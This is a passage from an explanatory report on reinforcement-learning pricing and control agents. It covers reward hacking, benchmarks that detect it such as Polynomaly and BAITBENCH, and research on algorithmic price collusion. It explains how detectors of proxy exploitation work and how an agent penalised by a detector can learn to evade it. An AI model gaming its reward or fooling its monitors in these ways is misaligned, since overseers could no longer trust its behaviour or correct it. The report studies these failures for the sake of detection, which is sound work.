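|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, first version | 98.3 | 98 | 100 |
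| Deep Q-network, more exploration | about 104 | about 95 | about 109 |
| PPO | 93.6 | 73 | 128 |
| PPO with memory | 95.0 | 78 | 122 |
| PPO with hidden information in training | 94.5 | 74 | 128 |
| Random draws from predicted prices | 107.9 | 77 | 140 |
| Repaired agent | 108.2 | 77 | 140 |

PPO is a widely used algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Zhu and Chang included the three PPO agents in the follow-up to rule out a weak learning algorithm as the cause. However, these agents earned 6 to 14 percent less than Hotel B in the same runs, and less than random draws from the predicted prices would have earned. An agent that had learned to maximise RevPAR would have earned at least as much as the random draws. The results therefore look more like undertraining, as with Rawat's ordering agent, than like proxy exploitation, as with the boat that circled for points.

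Removing the KL penalty from the repaired design (β = 0) supports the same conclusion. The agent earned 3.7 less than Hotel B, and it charged a higher average rate and sold fewer rooms, which is the opposite of filling the hotel at low rates.

The copy that picks the most likely price and the agents with a penalty or a forecast finished slightly ahead of Hotel B on RevPAR, so whether they failed depends on the goal. Zhu and Chang count any departure from Hotel B's results as misalignment, including higher revenue, but a hotel owner might be pleased with a RevPAR 1.84 above the competitor's. Hotel B's rule was also tuned by hand and may not be the best one. Guests would rather pay the first agent's 100 than Hotel B's average of 141. Zhu and Chang warn that their method would preserve any flawed or collusive pricing in the market it copies.

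A second simulation in the follow-up gives better evidence that a score can hide a difference in behaviour. In it, an agent bids for advertising space without seeing how much of the campaign's budget is left. An expert policy that could see the budget earned 0.482 per step. An agent that always made the expert's most likely bid earned almost as much, 0.475, but about 18 percent of its bids would have had to change to match the expert's distribution. An agent that drew at random from the predicted bids matched the distribution far better but earned slightly less, 0.467. An operator who cares about steady spending, and not only about value per step, may prefer the random draws.

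These results all come from simulations by two authors at a company, Blossom AI, who wrote the demand model, the competitor's rule and the standard of success. They acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the simulator to real bookings. The case for breaking a score into its parts doesn't depend on their interpretation, since a manager would notice the first agent's behaviour from occupancy and average rate whether it came from exploitation or bad training.

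### Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test whether a program could detect exploitation, using traffic and epidemic policies from their experiments on network size. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with the other policies' true rewards, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not the best possible, and must identify the problematic policies without access to the true reward.

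The baseline detectors let the unknown policy run and regularly measure how far its action probabilities are from those of the trusted policy in the same state. If a car stops where the trusted policy would almost certainly have accelerated, the distance is large. Pan and colleagues used two distance formulas, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (based on the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two) and the Hellinger distance. The anomaly score for a run is either the mean of its distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

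The benchmark's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50 percent, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent. The first task below has seven problematic and three acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs. An AUROC of 81 percent there means the detector scored the problematic policy higher in 17 of them.

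| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon (%) | Mean Hellinger (%) | Range Hellinger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging, speed measured in too few places | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

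Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task. Both detectors that use the mean did little better than guessing on the third task, where larger networks learned to stop cars on the slip road. Choosing the best detector for each task would give at least 71 percent on all of them, but an operator would have to choose before knowing which policies were bad.

The mean and the range can give different rankings because the mean measures the average distance from the trusted policy, while the range measures how much that distance varies. Suppose a detector checks a run of each policy 27 times. One policy differs from the trusted policy by 0.1 at every check, perhaps because it accelerates a little more gently. Another matches the trusted policy 25 times and differs by 0.9 twice, when it blocks the slip road. The mean distance is 0.1 for the gentle policy and 0.07 for the blocking one,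 so the harmless policy looks more suspicious. The range is 0 for the gentle policy and 0.9 for the blocking one. However, a policy that did the same harmful thing at every step would also have a range of 0.

These percentages come from so few policies that they could easily change. In the first task, moving one acceptable policy from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 33 points. The results are enough to show that none of these detectors works on every task, but not to show which is best for a particular kind of fault.

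### Different from trusted, but worse?

Small differences in action can also add up to a large difference in outcome. If an insulin agent gives slightly less than the trusted dose every five minutes, no single dose looks unusual, but the patient's glucose may climb all day. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prefer to compare state visitation, which would show the rising glucose as well as the smaller doses.

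Even with a good measure of how far a policy has moved from a safe one, an operator can't tell from the distance alone whether the change is an improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared a safe policy, an exploiting policy and one trained on the true reward in four small grid tasks. They penalized each policy for its distance from the safe policy, measured in state visitation, and looked for any penalty weight that would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. In 9 of 16 combinations of task, distance measure and type of policy, no weight did so in any of ten training runs, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploiting policy also ruled out the one trained on the true reward.

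Later detectors have better reported results. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports that automatic detectors tested in 15 environments flagged 81.7 percent of real cases (recall), and that 78.4 percent of the cases they flagged were real (precision). However, precision falls when exploitation is rare. For example, a hypothetical detector might flag 82 percent of exploiting runs and 5 percent of honest ones. If a fifth of all runs involve exploitation, 80 percent of its alarms are real. If only one run in a hundred does, 14 percent of its alarms are real, and staff may start to ignore them.

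### Records worth keeping

An operator should first record each part of the score separately, such as occupancy and average rate for a hotel, or energy use and discomfort for a building. The operator should also check averages against the worst cases. In the slip road example, average speed looked excellent, but the longest wait would have revealed the problem immediately.

The record of actions should include the situation in which the agent took each action. In the follow-up hotel study, Zhu and Chang trained an agent to set prices without seeing Hotel B's recent prices. About 1.2 percent of the agent's prices overall would have had to change to match Hotel B's distribution, but the figure was 3.2 percent early in the selling period when few rooms were left. When they tried to correct one such local weakness, the overall match got worse, so an operator who checks only the overall figure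 could also choose the wrong fix.

Staff can also log what the agent could observe and what a trusted policy would have done in the same states. In many plants and shops, the old controller can serve as the trusted policy. Large departures from its actions give staff a short list of decisions to examine, though its actions aren't necessarily right.

A language-model agent's finished work may not be enough to reveal exploitation. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used two language models to judge whether agents exploited them. In one task, the judges agreed on 41 cases of exploitation, and in all of them the evidence came from the agent's recorded steps and was not directly visible in its submitted code. The number of experiments an agent marked as worth keeping also helped distinguish exploiting runs from honest ones, with an AUROC of 76 percent.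 These results describe what the two judges found, so they don't show how often a person would have noticed the exploitation.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to build exploits into test environments so that a program can check with certainty, without a judge, whether an agent has used one. An operator could use such a test to find out whether an agent tends to take shortcuts, or whether a detector catches known ones. The test can't show that the real reward has no other loopholes.

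### When the agent trains against the detector

Designers can add a working detector's anomaly score to the reward as a penalty. Pan and colleagues suggest something like this, but warn that the agent will then optimise against the detector. Because the anomaly score is now part of the proxy, the agent can gain by finding harmful behaviour that the detector scores as normal.

Which exploits the detector misses then depends on how it summarises behaviour. If it compares only how often two hotels use each price over a month, an agent can keep the right proportions while charging its high prices on the wrong days. If it uses the range of distances from the trusted policy, an agent can avoid detection by departing from that policy by the same amount at every step. Such policies might have been rare before training, but afterwards they are among the easiest ways to keep an exploit's reward while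 avoiding the penalty. The detector's accuracy on earlier agents is therefore no longer a good guide to its accuracy on the trained agent.

A penalty can weaken a detector even if the agent finds no way around it. The method of Opryshko and colleagues checks a surprising new experience by training two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It discards the experience if the copy trained with it has a lower estimated return. A variant that kept the flagged experiences but gave them large negative rewards worked less well. The stored penalties stopped the temporary copies from learning the exploit, so comparing the copies revealed less about where a new experience would lead.

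Operators have reason to keep some checks, such as guest surveys or a monthly audit of waiting times, out of training entirely, so that the agent receives no reward for passing them. But if the designer keeps retraining and deploys whichever agent passes the audit, this selection favours agents that pass without serving guests well, and the audit gradually becomes part of the proxy.

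## Why do separately trained pricing agents arrive at high prices?

Zhu and Chang's hotel agent learned against a competitor whose pricing rule never changed. When both sellers learn, prices in simulated markets often end up well above the competitive level, even though the sellers are never told to cooperate and never exchange messages. Many researchers have reproduced this result but disagree about what causes it. The proposed causes require different conditions, so how likely real sellers are to end up with high prices depends on which explanation is correct.

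### The standard experiment

Much of this research uses a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms each sell one product, which costs them 1 per unit. Both post a price at the same time, and the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

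The 2 is each product's quality, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 sets how different the products seem to customers. When it is smaller, customers switch products more readily. The agent's reward is the firm's profit for the period, (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

If both firms charge 1.473, neither can increase its profit in that period by changing only its own price. This is the competitive equilibrium of the one-shot game, and each firm earns 0.223 per potential customer. A monopolist owning both products would charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 per potential customer on each. The agents choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, a range from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

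Each agent remembers the two prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs, and the agent stores a value for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, which makes 3,375 values. After charging price a in state s, earning profit π and reaching state s′, it changes one of them:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the prices a′ available in the new state. In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. If the stored value is 6.00, the profit is 0.322 and the best value in the new state is 6.20, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.322 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.03. The other 3,374 values do not change.

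In period t, the agent picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise charges the price with the highest value. With β at 0.000004, this probability is 67 percent after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 such markets. They stopped each one when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. With most settings, this took between several hundred thousand and several million periods.

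### How high the prices are

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs of agents in this market and measured their prices with a collusion index:

collusion index = (average learned price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price (1.473) and 1 at the monopoly price (1.925). The agents' average learned price was 1.775, which gives an index of (1.775 − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.67, or about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Despite its name, the index measures only how high prices are, so a high value doesn't show that the sellers coordinated.

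Calvano and colleagues use the same formula with profits in place of prices and report 85 percent. The two figures are consistent because profit changes little as prices approach the monopoly level. If both firms charge 1.775, each earns 0.322, which is 87 percent of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit.

The result holds across a wide range of settings. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the profit measure stayed between 70 and 90 percent. It was still 70 percent when they made demand fluctuate strongly from period to period.

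### Learned coordination

When the rival charges 1.775, a firm that cuts its price to about 1.60 earns roughly 10 percent more in that period. Calvano and colleagues think the agents pass up this gain because they have learned that the rival will respond with low prices, so a cut loses more profit later than it gains now.

An agent can learn to punish a rival's price cuts only if it remembers past prices and gives weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues tested these two conditions separately. When they lowered δ, the weight on future profits, from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit measure fell from 85 to 16 percent. Agents without memory also gained little. The spacing of the 15 available prices could by itself produce a value of about 12 percent, because the exact competitive price isn't among them. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, a short price war followed, though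 later work disputes whether this was a punishment.

In about half of the markets, each agent's policy was the best possible reply to the other's at the prices they actually charged. Across all markets, the average agent could have gained only 0.2 percent by switching to its best reply, so the agents weren't simply pricing badly.

Calvano and colleagues point out a weakness in the test with δ. When they lowered δ further, profits rose slightly again, which the theory of learned coordination doesn't predict. They think this happened because δ also affects how quickly new experience replaces old estimates. Lowering it therefore changes how well the agent learns as well as how much weight it gives future profits.

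### Prices that nobody tries again

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), agents that had no memory and gave no weight to the future arrived at high prices. In the paper's model, two firms sell identical products that cost them 2 each. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, split evenly if the prices are equal, and buy nothing above 10. The competitive price is therefore barely above 2, and the monopoly price is 10.

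Some of the agents updated only the value of the price they had just charged, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Across 100 runs, these agents settled at a median price of 8.34, and never below 5.06. Other agents knew the demand formula and the rival's price, so after each period they could work out what they would have earned at every other price. These agents settled at 2.13 in all 100 runs, after about 105 periods.

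An invented example shows how the first kind of agent gets stuck. Suppose both firms charge 8 and earn 3 each. A firm that cut its price to 7.9 would win every customer and earn 5.9. But when one firm's agent last tried 7.9, its rival was charging less and it sold nothing, so its estimate of the profit from charging 7.9 fell to 2.5. Because 2.5 is less than 3, the agent keeps charging 8 and never corrects the estimate.

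An agent that calculates the profit it missed at other prices learns that a lower price would earn more. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for a price of 7.9 rises to 2.84 after one period and 3.15 after two, and it then cuts its price. The rival soon does the same, and prices fall step by step.

Asker and colleagues prove that agents that ignore the future can settle only at a competitive equilibrium if they evaluate every price. If they evaluate only the price they charge, they can settle at any available price, depending on their initial value estimates.

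Random exploration, an obvious remedy, had limited success. Asker and colleagues let agents experiment for twice as long as the original agents had needed to settle, and prices still ended up high. A much more effective remedy was to tell the agents that a firm never sells less by lowering its price, which let them correct estimates that contradicted this.

Larger numbers of sellers also reduced prices. The table sets the results next to those of Calvano and colleagues, who used a different measure.

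| Number of sellers | Share of possible extra profit, Calvano and colleagues (%) | Runs ending above the competitive price, Asker and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 100 |
| 3 | 64 | 71.5 |
| 4 | 56 | 19.9 |
| 5 | Not reported | 12.1 |
| 10 | Not reported | 0.1 |

The steep fall in the last column depends on customers always choosing the cheapest seller. Asker and colleagues also used a demand formula like the one in Calvano and colleagues, where customers consider both price and their preferences between products. They still found high prices in 72 percent of runs with four sellers and 61 percent with six.

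These results seem to conflict with the finding that agents without memory gain little, but the experiments differ in more than one way, including how the agents explored. Calvano and colleagues' agents chose many prices at random for hundreds of thousands of periods. Asker and colleagues' basic agents explored only because their starting values were too optimistic, and they stopped once those values had fallen far enough.

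Asker and colleagues also studied agents that had memory and gave weight to future rewards. Evaluating every price still lowered these agents' prices considerably, though not to the competitive level. They compared these agents with similar ones that had no memory and concluded that much of the price increase was unrelated to punishment. High prices therefore don't require learned coordination, though it may raise them further.

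### Errors that move together

An agent can also try every price often and still be misled if it tries them at unrepresentative moments. Banchio and Mantegazza propose an explanation of this kind, which they call spontaneous coupling. According to the summary by Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, when two agents, each with two actions, learn slowly enough, their estimates of what the actions earn can become linked, and this sustains cooperation without any threat.

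Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. They earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 1 each if both charge the low one. If one charges the low price and the other the high price, the cheaper seller earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does.

Suppose two sellers each earn 3 when both set a high price and 1 when both set a low price, and a seller that sets the low price alone earns 5 while its rival earns 0. If the rival were equally likely to choose either price, the low price would earn 3 on average and the high price 1.5. However, two agents that have had similar experiences may hold similar estimates and switch prices at nearly the same time. If their prices match 90 percent of the time, the high price earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average and the low price earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so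 each agent learns to favor the high price. These averages accurately describe past earnings, but they don't predict what an agent would earn by lowering its price alone.

Baek and colleagues note that the link can disappear with other learning rates, and that the result comes from a game with only two actions. The result shows that punishment isn't needed for high prices, but it is weak evidence about how often real pricing systems would behave this way.

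### Demand models that leave out the rival

Many firms set prices with a method simpler than reinforcement learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that maximises predicted revenue, add the new result to the data and repeat. They often leave competitors' prices out of the curve because they can't observe them or prefer a simpler model.

Leaving out a rival's price biases the curve if the two prices tend to move together. Consider an invented market where

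sales of firm 1 = 60 − 2p₁ + p₂,

firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped, and neither firm has costs. The competitive price is 20 and the monopoly price is 30. If firm 1 raises its price by 1 and firm 2's stays the same, firm 1 loses 2 sales. If firm 2 usually raises its price by 1 at the same time, firm 1 loses only 1 sale. Firm 1 then concludes that its customers hardly mind higher prices, and charges more.

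Let r be the amount by which the rival's price typically rises in the data when a firm's own price rises by 1. The firm then estimates that each increase of 1 costs it 2 − r sales. If both firms are in this position and their prices have settled at p, each sells 60 − p. A firm that believes its curve is satisfied with its price when sales equal (2 − r) × p, so

60 − p = (2 − r) × p, which gives p = 60 ÷ (3 − r)

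With r = 0 the price is 20, the competitive level. With r = 0.5 it is 24, and with r = 1 it is 30, the monopoly level. If the two prices tended to move in opposite directions, r would be negative and the firms would charge less than the competitive price. Ignoring the rival therefore doesn't raise prices unless the firms' prices also tend to move together, which still needs to be explained.

Baek and colleagues show that firms can arrive at high prices even if they start independently. In their model, each firm posts random prices for a while and then follows its fitted curve. Prices end above the competitive level if the firms' average trial prices lie in a "best-response cone", meaning that all the firms would move their prices in the same direction if each gave its best response to the others' average trial prices.

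In the invented market, a firm's best reply to a rival's price of p is (60 + p) ÷ 4. If the two firms' average trial prices are 14 and 16, their best replies are 19 and 18.5, so both would raise their prices and the condition holds. If the averages are 10 and 19, the best replies are 19.75 and 17.5, so the first firm would raise its price, the second would lower its price, and the condition fails.

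The firms don't calculate best replies, since they ignore each other. But when the condition holds, their prices still move in the same direction, so the prices become correlated. This correlation flattens the fitted curves and pushes prices up further. Baek and colleagues prove that it doesn't fade as the firms keep following their curves.

If all firms have the same average trial price and vary it only slightly, firms that start below the competitive price reach the monopoly price in the long run. If they start between the competitive and monopoly prices, prices stay where they began. In the invented market, two firms that start at around 15 would end near 30, and two that start at around 25 would stay there.

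With two firms, the cones cover at least a quarter of all combinations of trial prices. Firms that start elsewhere end up inside a cone or on its edge, so another round of trials around those prices could lead to higher ones. The proofs assume identical firms, linear demand and a very long run. Baek and colleagues also simulated the method in a model of the Boston rental market with different kinds of flats and tenants. High prices appeared fairly quickly there too. The effect was strongest when landlords tried similar prices on the same side of the competitive level.

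### What continued experimentation changes

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reach a less worrying conclusion about the same kind of demand model. Their sellers keep adding small random changes to their prices instead of experimenting only at the start. Some sellers are oblivious and ignore the others' prices, and some are informed and include those prices in their demand model.

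If all sellers are oblivious and their random price changes shrink over time, prices can settle almost anywhere. Wu and Zeevi show three simulated runs with identical settings. One ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. They shrank the random changes at close to the best rate for a monopolist, so a schedule that suits a single seller may not be enough when there are competitors.

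If the random changes don't shrink, prices converge to the competitive level, and the formula above suggests why. The rival's price doesn't respond to the firm's random changes, so r approaches zero when those changes make up most of the variation in the data. When the random changes fade, r can stay at whatever value the firms' shared history happened to produce.

The high prices that Baek and colleagues find depend on sellers giving up experimentation. Wu and Zeevi argue that oblivious sellers, which don't model their competitors, have a reason to keep experimenting. The seller whose prices vary most learns its demand well while the others lose revenue, so each of the others would gain by varying its prices more. Constant variation also costs revenue, which informed sellers avoid by modelling their competitors. In a mixed market, informed sellers earn more than oblivious ones. Wu and Zeevi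 conclude that modelling competitors is the better choice whatever other sellers do, and that prices are competitive when every seller does it.

This conclusion assumes that sellers can observe their rivals' prices and will eventually notice the lost revenue. A landlord who knows only the rents in his own building may be unable to do either. Together, the two papers suggest that high prices are most likely when sellers start with similar prices, have no data on one another and are reluctant to experiment further.

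### Do stronger algorithms raise or lower prices?

One objection to the original experiment is that its agents learn too slowly to matter. If firms change prices every hour, a million periods is more than a century. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested whether soft actor-critic, a more modern method, is faster in the same market. It uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. An update after one price also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas an update in Q-learning changes only a single value.

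Frick's agents could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices changed hourly. In only 36 percent of cases were the high prices best replies to each other, meaning that the rival's response would have made a one-period price cut unprofitable. (The 36 percent is a share of simulations in Frick's abstract but a share of tested price cuts in the introduction.) In the remaining cases, a seller could have gained by cutting its price, but typically by only hundredths of a percent. The result is evidence that better learning methods reach high prices sooner, but not that they reach higher prices.

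Other improvements lower prices. Asker and colleagues' agents set competitive prices when they evaluated the prices they hadn't charged, and Wu and Zeevi's sellers did so when they modelled their rivals. Baek and colleagues cite a proof that one family of simple learning methods always converges to the competitive equilibrium.

Prices may also fall when each firm tunes its own algorithm to beat the other's. In most of these experiments, both agents have the same settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the choice of settings as a game between two designers. Each designer chooses one of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. Their two Q-learning agents then compete for 40,000 rounds, and each designer's score is its agent's average profit over all rounds, including those spent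 learning.

Carissimo and colleagues simulated all one million pairs of settings. In exactly one pair, neither designer could do better by changing only its own settings, and prices there were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required settings that the designers would not have chosen independently. This suggests that the usual experiments overstate the danger, although the agents here had only seven prices to choose from, never stopped exploring, and lost profit by exploring. A firm that trains its agent in a simulator before using it avoids that loss.

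People can also undermine the high prices that pricing agents learn to charge. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants played the part of firms in a laboratory. Some set their own prices, while others could delegate pricing to a trained Q-learning agent or use it as an adviser. The agent charges the monopoly price when it plays against itself. Between 45 and 86 percent chose to use it, depending on the version and round of the experiment. In the first game, prices were highest where people could delegate fully. By the fifth and last game, they were highest where no algorithm was available, because participants had learned to override the agent's advice and to undercut rivals who followed it.

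An agent can become stronger in several ways, and they don't all affect prices in the same way. Faster learning from experience makes it more plausible that sellers reach high prices soon enough to matter commercially. But better knowledge of what other prices would have earned tends to lower prices, at least when agents don't plan ahead.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors. They inferred which stations had adopted pricing algorithms and compared the stations' margins before and after adoption. According to Frick, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted algorithms too, and didn't change significantly when a station adopted one alone. Asker and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, report an increase of up to 38 percent.

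The comparison with lone adopters suggests that the algorithms weakened competition between neighbours. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations that adopted it alone should have gained too, but they did not. However, the margin is only part of the price. If a station earns 9 cents on a litre that sells for 1.50 euros, raising that margin by a third adds 3 cents, or 2 percent, to the price.

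The study can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software and didn't see the software itself. The stations might have used a learning agent, a fitted demand curve or a hand-written rule. Competing stations might also have bought from the same supplier, and then their prices could be linked without either algorithm learning anything about the other. Neighbours that adopted at about the same time may have been responding to some local change that would have raised margins anyway.

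The stations' margins rose gradually over about two years. Prices changed about once an hour, so there were roughly 17,500 price changes in that time. That is far too few for Q-learning of the kind that Calvano and colleagues simulated, and fewer than Frick's agents needed. If the stations' software learned to keep prices high, it either learned much faster than these agents or did much of its learning before the stations installed it. Frick also points out that human price-setters have taken a similar time to establish collusion, so the gradual rise isn't distinctive of algorithms.

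Normann and colleagues cite newer field studies of online retail and rental housing that also link pricing algorithms to higher prices, higher markups or coordination. But in October 2026, Wu and Zeevi still described the empirical evidence as sparse. Little is also known about which algorithms firms use. In a survey that Normann and colleagues cite, 27 percent of the companies selling pricing software to online merchants said their algorithms were self-learning.

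### Is this proxy exploitation?

The agents' reward in Calvano and colleagues' market is profit, which is correctly specified for a seller who wants profit but is a poor proxy for buyers' interests. Consumer surplus is the value that customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Using the standard formula for this type of demand, we calculate that it falls from 0.715 per potential customer at the competitive price to 0.445 at the average learned price, a loss of 0.270. The two firms together gain 0.198. The remaining 0.072 goes to nobody, because the share of potential customers who buy anything drops from 94 to 83 percent. A competition authority that counts benefits to buyers and sellers equally would therefore also see a loss.

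A seller can be harmed too, but for a different reason. When Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers face an informed rival, they earn less than they would in the competitive equilibrium, because their demand model is wrong even though their reward is correct.

A seller's incentive to fix such mistakes depends on whether its rival fixes them too. In the invented example where both firms charge 8 and earn 3, a firm that alone noticed the missed opportunity could earn 5.9 by undercutting the other. If both noticed, they would end up charging about 2.13 and earning less than 0.07 each. Each firm therefore has a reason to improve its own algorithm but not to want its rival to do the same, and together they would earn more if neither did.

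Competition law may not cover these cases. Calvano and colleagues point out that it typically targets explicit agreements, which their agents never make. Carissimo and colleagues suggest instead examining how the designers chose the algorithms' settings. They would treat the algorithms as lawful if each designer had tuned its own as the best response to its competitors', and as collusive if the designers had tuned them together. This test would catch a supplier that adjusts several competitors' software to raise their joint profit, but it would not help buyers who pay more because separate sellers happened to start with similar prices and stopped experimenting too soon.

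## Do learned policies stay stable when partners or conditions change?

Calvano and colleagues treated their pricing agents as stable once neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. A seller can't predict from this what will happen if its competitor installs different software. Researchers use "stable" in at least four senses, and a policy can be stable in one sense but not another.

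| What stays stable | How to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Keep training and see whether the policy changes | Two sellers keep adjusting to each other's adjustments |
| A physical system | Disturb it and see whether it returns to a safe state | Grid frequency swings more and more widely after a fault |
| Behaviour with new partners or conditions | Replace a partner or change the environment | Prices collapse when a seller meets an unfamiliar rival |
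| The choice of policy | Change the reward slightly and train again | A slightly smaller penalty leads to many more violations |

With enough exploration, Q-learning is certain to find the best policy for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. This guarantee doesn't extend to two agents that learn together, because each one's learning changes the other's environment. Still, Calvano and colleagues report that nearly all of their markets settled, although only 64 percent ended with constant prices. In the rest, the policies had stopped changing but prices cycled, usually over two periods.

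### A forced price cut

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers' policies had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. They set the price at the level that would earn that seller the most if its rival did not react. The rival kept following its learned policy, and the first seller returned to its own in the next period.

After one agent was forced to undercut its rival, both prices fell and then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. For example, the rival cut its price from a settled 1.78 to about 1.54. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases, because the profit lost during the price war exceeded the gain from undercutting.

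Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering. The researchers argue that this would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. They also found that harsher responses to price cuts went with higher profits across different learning settings.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

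Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs with learning and exploration switched off. The rival again responded to a price cut by lowering its own price in almost every pair, and prices recovered in 98 percent of them. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. This benefits the rival and gives it no undercutting to punish, yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered in the same way. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found price wars after price rises in the same market.

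Both disturbances end in the same way because of how the policies are structured. With learning off, each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually repeat. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or the same cycle, so prices in those markets would recover from any disturbance.

Training made prices return more often and sooner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the agents' tables with random values, prices returned in only 70 percent of trials and took about 14 periods, compared with 99 percent and 5 periods for trained pairs. The tables could also have held a real punishment rule, since the researchers wrote two by hand in the same format.

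The further fall in prices after a small cut is weaker evidence of punishment than it first seems. A policy stored as a table can assign any price to any state, so prices can drop much lower before they return to a high level. In the one market that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, prices first fell from every starting point except the one where they had settled, even when both sellers had deviated.

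### A more profitable deviation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a one-period price cut usually doesn't pay, since it lost money in 92 percent of their pairs. But a seller that knew its rival's policy could plan a whole sequence of prices. They calculated the best sequence against each rival, holding the rival's policy fixed, and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average.

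In an invented example, each seller normally earns 3 per period. A seller that cuts its price once earns 5, then 1 in each of the next two periods while prices recover, for a total of 7 instead of 9. But suppose a weakness in the rival's table makes the rival return to its high price immediately if the seller follows its cut with a certain middle price. The seller could then alternate between earning 5 and 2, an average of 3.5 per period, which is 17 percent more than it normally earns.

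The 17.5 percent gain is much larger than the 0.2 percent that Calvano and colleagues found the average agent could have gained. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the smaller figure as the gain from changing one price after prices have settled and then following the old policy. A longer plan can gain more because it can also exploit mistakes in states that the sellers normally never visit, and because small gains add up. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights on all future periods sum to 20, so gaining 0.9 percent of total discounted profit in every period adds up to about 17.5 percent overall.

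Part of the 17.5 percent probably comes from shorter training. The audit trained its agents for a fixed two million periods, with a restart every 10,000, rather than until their policies settled. In five further pairs trained until they settled, the best plan gained 10.4 percent on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that longer training reduces the possible gain without eliminating it.

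### The case for learned punishment

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) defend the original interpretation. They call collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if sellers have not discovered that a cut would be profitable. To distinguish the two, they simulated a market with identical products that cost sellers 1 and customers who would pay up to 2.

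Agents that explored at random and had no memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents with memory also priced competitively if they gave little weight to future profits, but earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits if they gave future profits enough weight. This is what we would expect if the agents had learned to punish. But agents that explored the way Asker and colleagues' basic agents did charged high prices even without memory or concern for the future.

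Calvano and colleagues also answer the objection about price rises. A seller using a grim trigger, a standard strategy in economic theory, charges a high price until its rival moves above or below the agreed price, and then charges the competitive price forever. Punishing price rises is therefore compatible with genuine collusion, although the researchers find it puzzling that the agents learned to punish them.

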